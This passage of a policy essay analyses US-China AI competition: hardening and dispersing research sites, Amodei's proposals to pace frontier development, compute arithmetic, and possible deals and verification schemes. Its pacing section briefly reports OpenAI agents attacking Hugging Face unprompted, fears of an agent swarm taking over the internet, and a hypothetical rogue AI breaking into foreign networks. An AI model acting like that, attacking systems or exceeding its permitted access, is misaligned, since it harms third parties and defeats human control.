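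Dispersal could greatly reduce what an attacker gains. If American companies spread their research evenly over ten sites and China destroyed four, 60% of the compute would remain. Assuming research speed rises with the square root of compute, work would continue at 77% of its previous speed, and the United States would lose less than three months of progress over the following year. If all the research took place at one site, destroying it would stop the work until the companies could rebuild.

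### Whether hardening calms a rival

Both strategies draw on the Cold War idea of a secure second strike. Mazarr wants resilience to play a similar role by preserving many ways to retaliate. The comparison is weaker for AI projects, because a project that survives an attack can keep improving its models, which might eventually help to find the enemy's missile submarines. A surviving submarine can retaliate, but it doesn't make the enemy's submarines easier to find. So protecting American AI projects would take away China's option of attacking them without removing the reason it might want to.

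Hardening could also tempt China to attack early. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take six to ten years to build if an ordinary one takes two. During that time, Beijing could watch the work and consider striking before it was finished. If it already feared an American monopoly, it might see the construction as proof that Washington was seeking one.

There is some basis for such a reading, since some American strategists recommend resilience as a way to compete. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper mainly about accidents, Jackson (2026) argues that even modest advantages in resilience could compound into decisive competitive ones.

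How threatening resilience looks to Beijing probably depends on what the United States protects. Chinese planners would have little reason to fear a better-defended power grid or a drill for restoring hospital computers. They would worry much more about a buried research cluster with its own power supply, especially if the most capable models were moved there out of view. To reassure Beijing, the United States could protect civilian infrastructure first and explain any such cluster before building it.

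China's resilience may matter more than America's. If Beijing is sure that its nuclear forces, command systems and economy could withstand anything American AI might do, it has little need to attack. Mazarr wants both sides to have this confidence. That would require American officials to see some benefit in China's new missile silos, but official policy is still to limit the damage that China's missiles could do.

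### Amodei's plan to slow down

Slower development would address two other causes of instability, namely the haste of a close race and the sudden shifts in power that can make an attack rational.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress mainly because of the risk of losing control of AI. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Amodei also cited an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to carry out, and feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet.

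The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of these agreements would need government support to overcome legal obstacles. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen in order, and training would continue throughout. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

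The first step has a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that those supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. That objection also applies to relations with China, because Beijing would have little reason to trust evaluators whom American companies had invited in and could ask to leave.

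In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable AI. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level once recursive self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add only 84 days. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Delays this short would hardly change how fast power appeared to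 Beijing to be shifting.

### Whether pacing gives the lead away

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sees two ways for a country to win the AI race, by producing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. An owner cannot recall a model that anyone can download, so rules requiring recalls would discourage American companies from releasing open weights, where China already leads. Slower research could also let China reach superintelligence first.

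In response to the second worry, Parrack argues that the main American advantage over China is in compute, where the lead is worth several years, rather than research, where it is worth a few months. Parrack defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute that labs spend on it, while continuing to put AI to use. Under pacing, the United States could give up some research speed and keep its roughly nine-to-one advantage in compute.

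With 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, a leading American lab could match the Chinese lab's research using 29% of its own compute. If it limited itself to twice the Chinese lab's research compute, it would still work about 1.4 times as fast and would be five months ahead after a year if the two labs started level. It could use the rest of its compute for safety, security and serving customers.

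Pacing would shrink the American lead if China can copy American advances. In the earlier example, in which copying held the lead at eight months, the lead would settle at four if pacing halved what compute added each year. American officials might not accept losing half of their lead. Better security would limit the loss by reducing how much China could copy, and Parrack sees the time to improve security as one of the main benefits of pacing.

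Parrack also argues that a lab working at a steadier pace might progress about as fast as one that rushed, because it could avoid setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and the company has told more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. The argument is plausible for short delays, but nobody has yet tested it over several years.

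Parrack considers three things that could undermine the argument: China might pool its compute in one project while American companies could not, export controls might fail, or the United States might accidentally slow down too much. Export controls look particularly uncertain. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group describes Washington as choosing between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them robustly, and expects something in between.

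### A deal that China might accept

Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also supports three bills on chip controls. This combination suits a government that wants to slow down and stay ahead, but it gives China little reason to agree. Chinese officials and scholars have already objected to rules that would lock in the American advantage.

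Salib (2026), writing with Simon Goldstein in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. China would slow down, and in return Washington would not carry out the threat.

The offer would give Beijing something to gain from slowing down, which Amodei's plan largely lacks. It could also go wrong. The obvious threat is to restrict chip sales, but China has been reluctant to buy the American chips it is allowed to have, and the threat will weaken as Chinese factories improve.

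The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Parrack's. A threat works only if the side making it will hold back once it gets what it wants, so a deal would probably require Washington to let China buy more compute. But the argument that the United States can slow down without losing its lead depends on China having much less compute. American negotiators would have to decide how much of that advantage to give up for a slower race.

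### Checking that both sides keep their word

Any agreement on pace would require each government to know roughly how much compute the other was using for research. This is difficult because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and because inspectors might learn valuable secrets.

The difference in compute also means that the same inspections would reassure Washington much more than Beijing. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, each agrees to use no more than 0.2 units for frontier research, and inspectors could overlook 5% of a country's chips. China could secretly add 0.05 units to its research, making it about 12% faster, while the United States could add 0.45 units, making its research 80% faster. To give China equal confidence, inspectors would need to account for all but about 0.6% of American chips.

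The United States could reduce this problem by accepting stricter inspections than China, but that would be hard to defend in Congress. The governments could also set the limits high enough that small violations would not matter, though the agreement would then do less to slow the race.

### Narrower agreements

Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on its most dangerous risks. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September is an example of such cooperation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives some theoretical support for starting with these risks. It models the race as a series of games and finds that shared risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create the conditions for cooperation.

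Agreements of this kind mainly address accidents and misunderstandings. If a rogue American AI system broke into Chinese networks, a working communication channel might stop Beijing from mistaking the intrusion for a deliberate attack.

Britain has proposed a broader agreement. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law.

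The G20 includes both the United States and China, and Xi has already said that AI must remain under human control, so that central principle may be easy to agree on. The independent checks could matter more, because they might give Beijing information about American AI from a source other than Washington or the companies. But the announced aims do not include a limit on how far ahead one country may get. An American superintelligence that obeyed the president perfectly would satisfy the principle of human control, and Beijing might fear it more because of that obedience.
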